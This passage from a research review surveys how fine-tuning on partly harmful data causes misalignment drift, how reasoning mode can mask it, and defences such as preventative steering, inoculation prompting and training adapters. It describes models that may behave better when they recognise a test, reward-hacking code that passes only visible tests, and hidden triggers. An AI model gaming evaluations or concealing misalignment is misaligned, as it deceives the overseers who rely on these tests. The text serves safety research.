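Kaplan first compared each model's two sets of answers, which he calls a null test. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The main comparisons use the model trained only on correct answers as the reference.

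The smallest detectable drift is the smallest change the test would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the result would vary between repetitions. For self-interest, it was about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points in the same model without reasoning, and 8 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The test is most sensitive when Qwen reasons because the model then gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. With the 35 harmful requests, a change had to be at least 11 to 23 points to be detectable.

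Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A better judge would help much less, since the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

Many studies report changes far smaller than this test could detect. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Asking the same eight questions hundreds of times does not produce that many independent answers, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A small change on the eight standard questions is therefore weak evidence about a single model.

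Even a rate of misaligned answers well above the noise may come from training data that is unusual but harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on answers with scatological themes. The first gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time and the second 4.5%. A study of harmful data therefore needs a matched harmless dataset for comparison.

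### What a finding of "no change" can hide

Researchers who find no drift should report how much their test could have missed. Kaplan does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice and tested with reasoning on, the interval for self-interest ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9. With 25% harmful advice and reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the test found no drift but could have missed a drop of about 9 points.

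A bound applies only to the trait and setting tested. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of question into one score. After training on fully harmful advice, this score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the score on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points, and the score on oversight questions fell by about 16, a borderline result. He wrote new questions on these two traits for the main study, because traits chosen for their large effects tend to show smaller ones when tested again. With the new questions, the estimated drop for self-interest was 12 points.

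Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Since some behaviours were already common before training, they divided each increase by the room left for it:

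Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate after. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 0% to 50%.

On average across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on this scale. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but deception rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misaligned answers to the standard questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

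The standard questions still indicated the overall size of the change well, and their results had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average across all eight behaviours. Some of the differences between individual behaviours may also be training noise, because the team trained each model only once on each dataset. But a developer worried about deception should test for it directly.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

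Kaplan's main result comes from changing a setting without changing the model. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the user can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B has no such reasoning phase. Kaplan tested both models' answers and measured their activations with the code for Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor.

The table shows the drift in self-interest in percentage points, where negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers. The internal reading is for power-seeking, the closest of the seven traits to self-interest, and is given as a share of its shift at the full dose.

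| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, internal reading | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed substantial drift at much lower percentages. The difference also appeared on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, where the model trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful advice on 2% of questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, could miss the drift, release the model, and then switch off reasoning to save money.

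A second judge, which rated answers on a finer scale from 1 to 7, also found no drift at 75% with reasoning on. The reference model already got the top score on 97% of its answers.

The internal readings mostly match the answers Qwen gave without reasoning. At 75%, both had reached 71% of their full shift. The exact match is partly luck, because two training runs on the same data gave power-seeking readings that differed by 16% of the full shift. Llama also drifted on both measures, but they match less closely than Kaplan suggests. At 75%, its internal reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while its self-interest drift had reached only 61%.

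The readings can also shift when the training data is harmless. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading without making its answers less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Without the model trained on correct advice for comparison, someone looking at the activations would have seen a large shift towards power-seeking that meant very little.

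The gap between drift with and without reasoning is probably smaller than in the headline numbers. Kaplan measured the 75% model without reasoning in three separate experiments, and the drift was 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The figure of 1.2 with reasoning may be too low, because he discarded answers in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning and asked the question again. When he cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the drift was 4.4 points. He also used different servers for some of the models with reasoning, which could shift a result by up to 3 points. The gap remains large on any of these figures.

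Kaplan's study is also a single-author preprint that tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions in chat format, with one training run for most doses. Kaplan also trained both models on risky financial advice. Llama's self-interest drift was 41 points, but Qwen's was 6 with reasoning on, and Qwen's drift was not statistically significant once he excluded answers that took no clear position. He did not report results for the financial version of Qwen with reasoning off, so the evidence that reasoning conceals drift comes from medical data alone.

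It is also unclear whether larger models behave the same way. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice without reasoning and found misaligned answers when they tested it with reasoning. That agrees with Kaplan's result at 100%, but Chua and colleagues did not try mixed data.

Reasoning might explain some other findings of "no change". Domingues and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B hardly moved on any behaviour, with an average shift of 0.001. They suggest this was because their adapters left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Reasoning could also have contributed if the model reasoned before answering, although Kaplan's smaller Qwen drifted at the full dose even with reasoning on. Testing the same fine-tuned models without reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

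### How much reasoning it takes

A few sentences of reasoning removed much of the drift from Qwen's answers. Kaplan let the model reason up to a fixed token limit, then had it answer. At a dose of 75%, the drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 with a limit of 256 tokens. Higher limits made little further difference. At 100%, the drift fell from 39.8 to 20.4 points with the same limit, and levelled off at around 16 with higher ones.

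Most of the 256-token runs ended before the model had finished reasoning, so it did not need to reach a conclusion. Kaplan therefore tested whether the content mattered at all. He replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either a row of dots or one sentence about thinking carefully, repeated over and over. These are the results for self-interest, again in percentage points:

| Before the answer | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
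|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| Repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| Repeated sentence | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning | −4.7 | −17.5 |

The model's own reasoning clearly had a larger effect than the filler. It is less clear whether the filler had any effect, because only one of the four differences between filler and no filler was statistically significant. Kaplan had first tried more meaningful filler, including a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers that followed were about the trip.

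### Hidden, overridden or not expressed

The model might have bad intentions and conceal them behind good answers. Kaplan checked for this by scoring the last part of the reasoning in the same way as the answers. At a dose of 75%, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. At 100%, the more common mismatch was aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer, in 22 of 335 cases. This is decent evidence against concealment, but the check is rough because he had validated the judge only on answers. Models can also learn to write innocent-looking reasoning.

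Another explanation is that reasoning pushes every model towards the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. Even the reference model gave more aligned answers with reasoning. A rough calculation suggests how much this could explain. With reasoning off, 87.8% of the reference model's answers were aligned, compared with 57.4% for the 75% model, so the odds of an aligned answer fell by a factor of 5.3:

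(87.8 / 12.2) / (57.4 / 42.6) ≈ 5.3

With reasoning on, the reference model started at 96.6%. If harmful training had reduced the odds by the same factor, the rate would have fallen about 12 points, to about 84%. Kaplan measured a drift of 1.2 points. The ceiling could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but the drift with reasoning on is still much smaller than the ceiling alone would explain.

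Reasoning might instead let the model's original safety training override what it learned from the harmful data. This would explain why real reasoning works better than dots. But reasoning does not reliably have this effect in other models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models and trained a simple classifier on the activation at the first reasoning token. The classifier predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the model would eventually refuse a request.

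Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They also found that the outcome was mostly settled after the first fifth of the reasoning, which fits Kaplan's finding that a short, unfinished burst of reasoning is enough.

Other studies suggest that reasoning can make a model either safer or riskier. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that in the Qwen3 family, reasoning made mid-sized models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gave eight models examples of reasoning that took shortcuts, and most of the models became more misaligned than when given control examples.

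The remaining explanation is that the harmful training mainly affected direct answers. Kaplan's training data contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned to give bad advice when it answers immediately but kept most of its old behaviour when it reasons first. The drift would then be in the weights but not show in answers that follow reasoning. This could explain why Ri and colleagues found smaller effects, since nobody had fine-tuned their models on harmful direct answers. It could also explain why dots may help a little, if they make the situation look more like reasoning.

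Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern that does not involve reasoning. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions no more than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. When the researchers told the models to write their answers as Python strings, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. The misalignment grew with the share of insecure code, but it was visible only when the prompt resembled the training data. Answering without reasoning may have the same effect on Kaplan's model as the Python format had on these models.

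"Not expressed" seems the best description of the result, perhaps with some overriding as well. Kaplan proposes testing this directly by training on the same harmful answers with reasoning included. If the drift then appears with reasoning on, the missing reasoning in the original data was probably the cause.

Kaplan took his internal readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything, so we would expect them to match the answers in that mode. Reading the activations at the end of the reasoning would be more informative. If they had returned to those of the reference model, the reasoning would have changed the model's state. If they were still shifted while the answers looked normal, concealment would be more plausible.

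Kaplan treats the answers without reasoning as the better guide to what the model learned, which is reasonable for testing whether training had an effect. But answers with and without reasoning come from the same weights, and neither kind better represents the model's character. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know how it behaves in each setting where people will use it.

### When the model recognises the test

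Any test based on answers can miss drift if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring. However, if nearly all the questions look like tests, comparing them gives only weak evidence of how the model would treat real users.

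He also counted how often the model, in its reasoning, mentioned being tested. The original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The rate was highest, at 75%, in an experiment where he did no fine-tuning and instead placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question. The answers in that experiment showed no drift, although the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

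Kaplan takes the absence of drift in that experiment as a sign that test recognition did not affect his results. But a model that behaved well because it recognised a test could also mention testing often and show no drift. The low rate of such mentions in the medical models is better evidence for his view, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Other research on the question is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

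*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then got safer scores on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. This matters for drift because ordinary training data could contain similar documents, and a model's score might then improve without any change in how it treats users. The format of the test can also mislead. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a model whose chat answers looked fine after chat training but which was still misaligned in agent tasks.

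### What outsiders and developers can measure

An outside evaluator can ask a model the same questions at different times and compare the answers. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But this comparison requires answers from before the change. If nobody collected them and the provider has withdrawn the old version, the evaluator can no longer get them.

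Outsiders can sometimes also switch reasoning on and off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge the reliability of sources, did this with three closed Claude 4.5 models and found the same weaknesses in both modes. Kaplan argues that testing without reasoning can recover much of what internal readings would show, but this depends on how completely the switch turns reasoning off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that released models with such a switch still behave partly as if they were reasoning when the switch is off. A test in that mode could therefore underestimate the drift in direct answers.

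Counting how often a model runs out of tokens before answering can also show that it has changed, and this doesn't require a judge. The original Qwen almost never ran out, but it did so at least once on 30% of questions after training on correct medical advice and on 40% after training on harmful advice. Because training on correct advice had nearly the same effect, the count is of little use for telling whether the change is bad.

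Developers can measure activations and also train comparison models that make both kinds of measurement easier to interpret. Kaplan recommends fine-tuning twice, with and without the questionable data, and testing both versions alongside the unmodified model. The unmodified model is necessary because the two fine-tuned versions may share a fault. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off, and lowered Llama's by 19 points. Comparing only the two fine-tuned versions would not have shown this drop.

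## Can a trait be kept out by supplying it during training?

Testing may show that a dataset gives a model an unwanted trait, but the developer may still need the data. Bad examples can be hard to find among thousands of useful ones, and some examples teach both a skill and a fault. Two methods aim to keep the trait out when a developer trains on such data. Both bring out the trait during training and stop when training ends. Preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations, and inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts.

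### Steering towards the trait

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in the same 2025 work as persona vectors. Grant and colleagues, who compared the two methods in detail, carry it out in four steps:

1. Extract a direction *v* for the trait by contrasting answers that show it with answers that do not.
2. During fine-tuning, add a fixed multiple of *v* to the activation of every token at one layer.
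3. Train an adapter on the suspect data as usual, keeping *v* and the original weights fixed.
4. Remove *v* and use the model normally.

If *h* is the model's own activation and ε is the strength, the steered activation is

*h̃* = *h* + ε*v*

Pushing a model towards evil during training makes it less evil afterwards. To see why, suppose a single number measures how evil the model's activation is. The number starts at 1, but the training data fit best when it is 4. Without the push, training changes the weights so that the number rises, reaching 4 if training lasts long enough.

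Now suppose the developer adds 5 during training. The later layers receive 6, which is too high for the data, so training lowers the model's own number. It settles at −1, because −1 + 5 = 4, the value that fits the data. When the developer removes the 5, the model's number is still −1, so the model is less evil than it was at the start.

If the error is (*h* + ε − 4)²/2, training moves *h* by an amount proportional to

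4 − (*h* + ε)

This is 4 − 1 = 3 without the addition and 4 − 6 = −2 with it, so the pull reverses. Adding only 2 would weaken the pull without reversing it, and adding 3 would cancel it. A real model has thousands of such numbers, and training usually stops before they settle, but the example matches several experimental results.

### Asking for the trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed inoculation prompting in parallel, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leaves the replies unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. The developer then drops the instruction after training.

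Tan and colleagues first tried this on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

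They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it when the instruction was removed. This is useful if the developer wants the narrow behaviour, but it means the method does not make bad code safe to learn from. However, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) states that inoculation prompting and preventative steering both make narrow misalignment harder to learn.

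Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the replies less surprising. Telling a model that it is evil already makes an evil reply more likely, so training has less to change. This fits the persona account and could also explain the teaching control in the original insecure-code experiment, where the legitimate request acted as an unplanned inoculation.

Some of their other experiments support this explanation. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented misalignment, while a similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, they first taught a Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. The effect was weaker when they tried the same approach with "You are Alice" and capital letters.

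The developer may not need to know which examples are harmful. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code and put a secret trigger in each insecure example. They also added an instruction to every example that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This greatly reduced the trigger's effect, even though the instruction did not name the trigger.

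Wichers and colleagues focused more on training data that rewards shortcuts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. Training with two of the four instructions that asked for this kind of cheating led the model to write more correct solutions than it had before training. It had apparently learned to answer programming questions without learning to cheat as much. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

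One suggested way to choose an instruction is to test how strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the base model did not follow any of the instructions, so the test could not rank them.

Small changes in wording can also change how well inoculation works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation did not significantly reduce task performance on clean data, although it made one model worse at following instructions.

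### Comparing them at matched strength

To compare the two methods fairly, they must be set to similar strengths. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 examples of extreme "evil" advice. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the reply recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. They then made a second version of the dataset with every reply in capital letters. An ideal defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be cruel.

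The strength of preventative steering depends on ε. A single repeated instruction protects more strongly than a varied set, so the team adjusted the strength of inoculation prompting by changing how many instructions they drew from at random. They chose the smallest set that preserved at least half of the capitalisation, which had three instructions, and then the steering strength that came closest to matching that set, which was ε = 2.

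On the questions used for this choice, the evil score was 91.9 out of 100 without a defence, 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with preventative steering. The share of capital letters fell from 99.4% to 54.8% with inoculation prompting and to 50.8% with preventative steering. The table shows results on a separate set of questions.

| Defence during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
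|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Five instructions | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three instructions | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One instruction | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Either method can almost completely prevent the trait, but at settings strong enough to do so, the model also fails to learn the harmless habit. A developer fine-tuning for a particular tone or format could lose much of it. Weak settings interfered less with the habit, particularly for steering, but also gave less protection against the trait. On milder evil data without the capitals, the main settings reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3 with steering and 2.0 with inoculation.

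The training recipe also affects how much of a wanted trait is lost through inoculation. When Grant and colleagues used Tan's recipe with a single evil instruction, the model kept 39% of the capitalisation instead of 2%, while the evil score was only 10% of its level without inoculation. Among other differences, this recipe trained for one pass through the data instead of three and calculated the loss only on the replies.

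The defence usually has to match the trait it is meant to keep out. A random vector of the same length as the evil vector left the evil score at 98% of its undefended level, and a sycophancy vector left it at 95%. Random sentences left it at 97%, and neutral instructions at 95%. Instructions to be sycophantic had a less predictable effect, leaving scores between 12.1 and 84.0.

The method is limited in practice because a developer has to know which trait to guard against. Few people would think to guard against malice when training a model on unpopular tastes in music. Measuring drift in a trial run without the protection could help identify the trait before the final run.

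The methods differ most when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of about 92 and trained it further on the same kind of data. With preventative steering, its final score was 61 points lower than without a defence, but with the three instructions it was only 0.7 points lower. At ε = 9, steering lowered the score by 88.4 points.

A single instruction did somewhat better on a model with a milder trait. The model started with a score of 34.3, and with the instruction it ended about 5 points lower on average than after training without a defence, compared with 28 points lower with steering. The one-number example may explain why steering works better. If the model is already at 4 and the developer adds 5, training lowers the model's own number from 4 towards −1. If an instruction only makes the data unsurprising, training changes little.

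Steering is not always the better choice. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after steering, with the two matched in strength as closely as the team could manage. Steering also did little to reduce hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell from 99.3 to 86.0.

### What the defences do to training

Grant and colleagues looked for the reversal in the one-number example inside a real model. For each token in the training data, they calculated the direction in which a change in the activation would most reduce the loss. If this direction is *g* (the negative of the gradient), they measured

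*C* = cosine similarity between *g* and *v*

averaged over tokens. A positive *C* means that training pulls the model towards the trait, and a negative *C* means that it pulls the model away.

Before fine-tuning began, *C* for the evil direction was 0.0122 without a defence, 0.0145 with neutral instructions, 0.0023 with inoculation and −0.0214 with steering. Inoculation therefore nearly cancelled the pull and steering reversed it, while neutral instructions did not reduce it. All of these values are small, as expected when the activation has thousands of dimensions and most of what the model learns from a reply is unrelated to evil.

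The models' activations after training fit this pattern. With the vector removed, the steered model's projection onto the evil direction was 7.0 lower than the original model's, so steering had left the model further from the trait than it started, as in the example. The projection rose by 2.2 in the model trained with inoculation and by 5.7 in the model trained without a defence.

To test whether the pull causes the trait, the team manipulated it during one pass through the data. Forcing it away from evil reduced the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil on harmless data produced a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. However, forcing the pull towards evil on the evil data made the answers much less coherent, and both kinds of forcing broke the model when continued for longer.

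The reversal cannot be the whole explanation, though. Merely removing the pull along the evil direction left the model almost as evil as before (89.6), presumably because training can reach the same trait through other directions. Removing this component weakened preventative steering but did not eliminate its effect; the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2. It made no difference to inoculation, which must therefore depend on something else.

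The size of the change in *C* also does not reliably predict how well a defence works. Steering changed *C* more than inoculation did in all nine combinations of trait and model in the main comparison, but it did not always protect better. For hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, steering reversed the pull but still mostly failed to protect the model.

If a defence works by making the trait unsurprising, it should lower the model's loss on replies that show the trait. Inoculation reduced the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, but steering at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97. Steering lowered the loss only at strengths up to about ε = 1, yet its protection kept improving at higher strengths. This explanation therefore fits inoculation but not strong steering.

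The two measurements are mathematically related. If *L* is the total loss and *g*ₜ is the direction for token *t*, then

d*L*/dε = −Σ *g*ₜ · *v*

As the developer adds steering, the loss falls while the total pull is towards the trait and rises once the pull is away from it. In the one-number example, the error is smallest when the developer adds 3, which is where the pull changes direction. Adding 7 would make the number 8 and raise the error to 8, from 4.5 without steering. Training would then pull the number down harder than when the developer adds 5, so a higher loss can accompany a stronger defence.

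Grant and colleagues suggest using *C* as a quick check before training. The check correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. At a strength of 5, the evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4. However, the failed hallucination vector would have passed the check, so the developer would still need to test the trained model.

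### Traits that return with a cue

A trait can remain even if the model scores low on it after training. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts could still make their inoculated models misaligned, including a prompt that was about writing code and did not ask for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model scored much better on the standard test but still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts.

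The model may have learned to be evil when the context resembles the inoculation instruction, rather than not learning to be evil. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those from the instruction, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than comparing the wording alone. Developers could use activation similarity to decide which prompts to test first.

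Changing the instruction's vocabulary does not seem to solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training with an invented word that marks a context as unsafe. Every tested prompt that contained the word increased misalignment. Even telling the model that the word did not apply to the context often brought the misalignment back, though the effect varied widely between training runs.

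Grant and colleagues found that the results of both methods depended on the system prompt used in testing. They trained their models with one short system prompt, then retested them with Qwen's default prompt. The evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from about 32 to 1.2 for the inoculated one, but by only 6.7 points for the model trained without a defence. Much of the evil behaviour that remained despite the defences was apparently tied to the original system prompt. A test that used only the default prompt would have made both defences look nearly perfect.

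Developers should test inoculated models with several system prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests them both without a system prompt and with the inoculation instruction restored, which is a useful minimum. But if the instruction explicitly asks for malice, a malicious answer may partly be obedience. Prompts that resemble the instruction without asking for anything harmful are a better test of what remains of the trait.

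### Side effects on refusals

Adding a trait's direction can also change behaviour the developer did not mean to affect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for changes in how often models refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at strengths up to 3.

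Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests each model fulfilled and its hallucination score after steering. Before steering, trait scores across both datasets were between 89% and 100%.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
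| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the change in refusals had happened by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series. A developer who checked only the trait, coherence and general knowledge could have missed the main effect, which was the change in refusals.

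In this case the side effect looks beneficial. The models fulfilled many more harmful requests after fine-tuning on hallucination data than after fine-tuning on sycophancy data (61% versus 8% for Llama). Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mostly have counteracted this damage. The hallucination direction may partly represent answering when the model should decline, whether the question is unanswerable or harmful.

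However, the team did not report the original models' results on the refusal tests, so it is unclear whether steering restored the original behaviour or made the models more cautious than the originals. They also did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused too much would still look safer on these tests.

Sycophancy steering produced smaller and less consistent changes. Llama fulfilled 11.9% of HarmBench requests, up from 8.2%, but its rate for unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen model showed no overall change on HarmBench, but its XSTest rate rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run without confidence intervals, so small differences like Llama's may be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the drops of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering, because they appeared in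 all three models.

Side effects are also common when researchers steer a model as it generates text. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three models. The effects were often asymmetric, so changing one behaviour could affect another without the reverse being true. They could largely predict the effects from the unsteered model's activations. Such predictions might also help with preventative steering, but the experiments did not cover steering during training.

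### Removing the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training instead of adding it. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, the method replaces each activation with

*h* − (*h* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*h* · *u*₂)*u*₂ − …

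CAFT also removes these directions when calculating how to adjust the weights, so the model has to learn the task without using them. In the one-number example, this is like holding the number at zero during training, so the data can neither raise nor lower it. This approach may have a weakness, since Grant and colleagues found that removing only the training pull along the evil direction did not stop the model from learning evil. CAFT is more thorough because it also removes the concept from the activations and can remove several directions.

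*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and the paper's own method in nine setups, each with a trait to keep and a trait to suppress. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off between keeping one trait and suppressing the other than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three setups with traits that a prompt could not bring out, but preventative steering did well in two of them.

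### Training the trait into a separate adapter

The method that Riché and colleagues propose keeps the idea of supplying the trait but puts it into weights that the developer later discards:

1. Train one low-rank adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach a second adapter, and train the second one on the real data.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

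With the first adapter attached, the model already shows the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. For example, the team translated harmful extreme-sports advice into French and tried to teach a Qwen model to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on ordinary chat data that another model had rewritten to be misaligned. In this setup, the method suppressed misalignment better than inoculation prompting and kept a similar amount of French.

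The harmful examples used to train the first adapter can cover different subjects from the real task. Across six setups, adapters trained on unrelated subjects worked about as well as those trained on the task's own questions. But the trait has to match, since adapters with an unrelated trait gave less protection than matching ones, and random adapters gave none.

This approach can also suppress abilities that a prompt cannot bring out. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher that shifted each letter by a different amount, aiming to teach it French but not the cipher. The original model could not use the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training text contained no ordinary French words.

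The basic version strongly suppresses the unwanted trait but keeps less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The team therefore tried two versions with gates, small trained components that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts on each token. One kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The other, which also adjusted the second adapter, kept roughly as much of the wanted trait as training without a defence and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering.

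The averages across the nine setups have wide confidence intervals, and the best method varied between setups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The adapters also require more work, because a developer has to produce examples of the unwanted trait and train a harmful adapter before starting on the real task.

The adapter's clearest advantage over inoculation prompting may be that fewer cues bring the trait back. In three setups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait again when a prompt denied the original instruction, copied its sentence structure or reused its keywords. The basic adapter added no such cues, while the first gated version had a few weak ones and the second had some clearly visible ones. An automated search through 20 conversations per model found no new cues in the basic version or the first gated one, though the team calls this weak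 evidence. The adapter is absent after training, so it cannot be a cue itself, but the search might have missed others.

### Does steering survive later fine-tuning?

A model that leaves training in good condition may still go through further fine-tuning, often by someone else. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied this for steering that developers build permanently into a model's weights. If *W* is a weight matrix and *d* is a direction of length 1, a developer can weaken that direction in the matrix's output with

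*W*′ = *W* − *a* · *dd*ᵀ*W*

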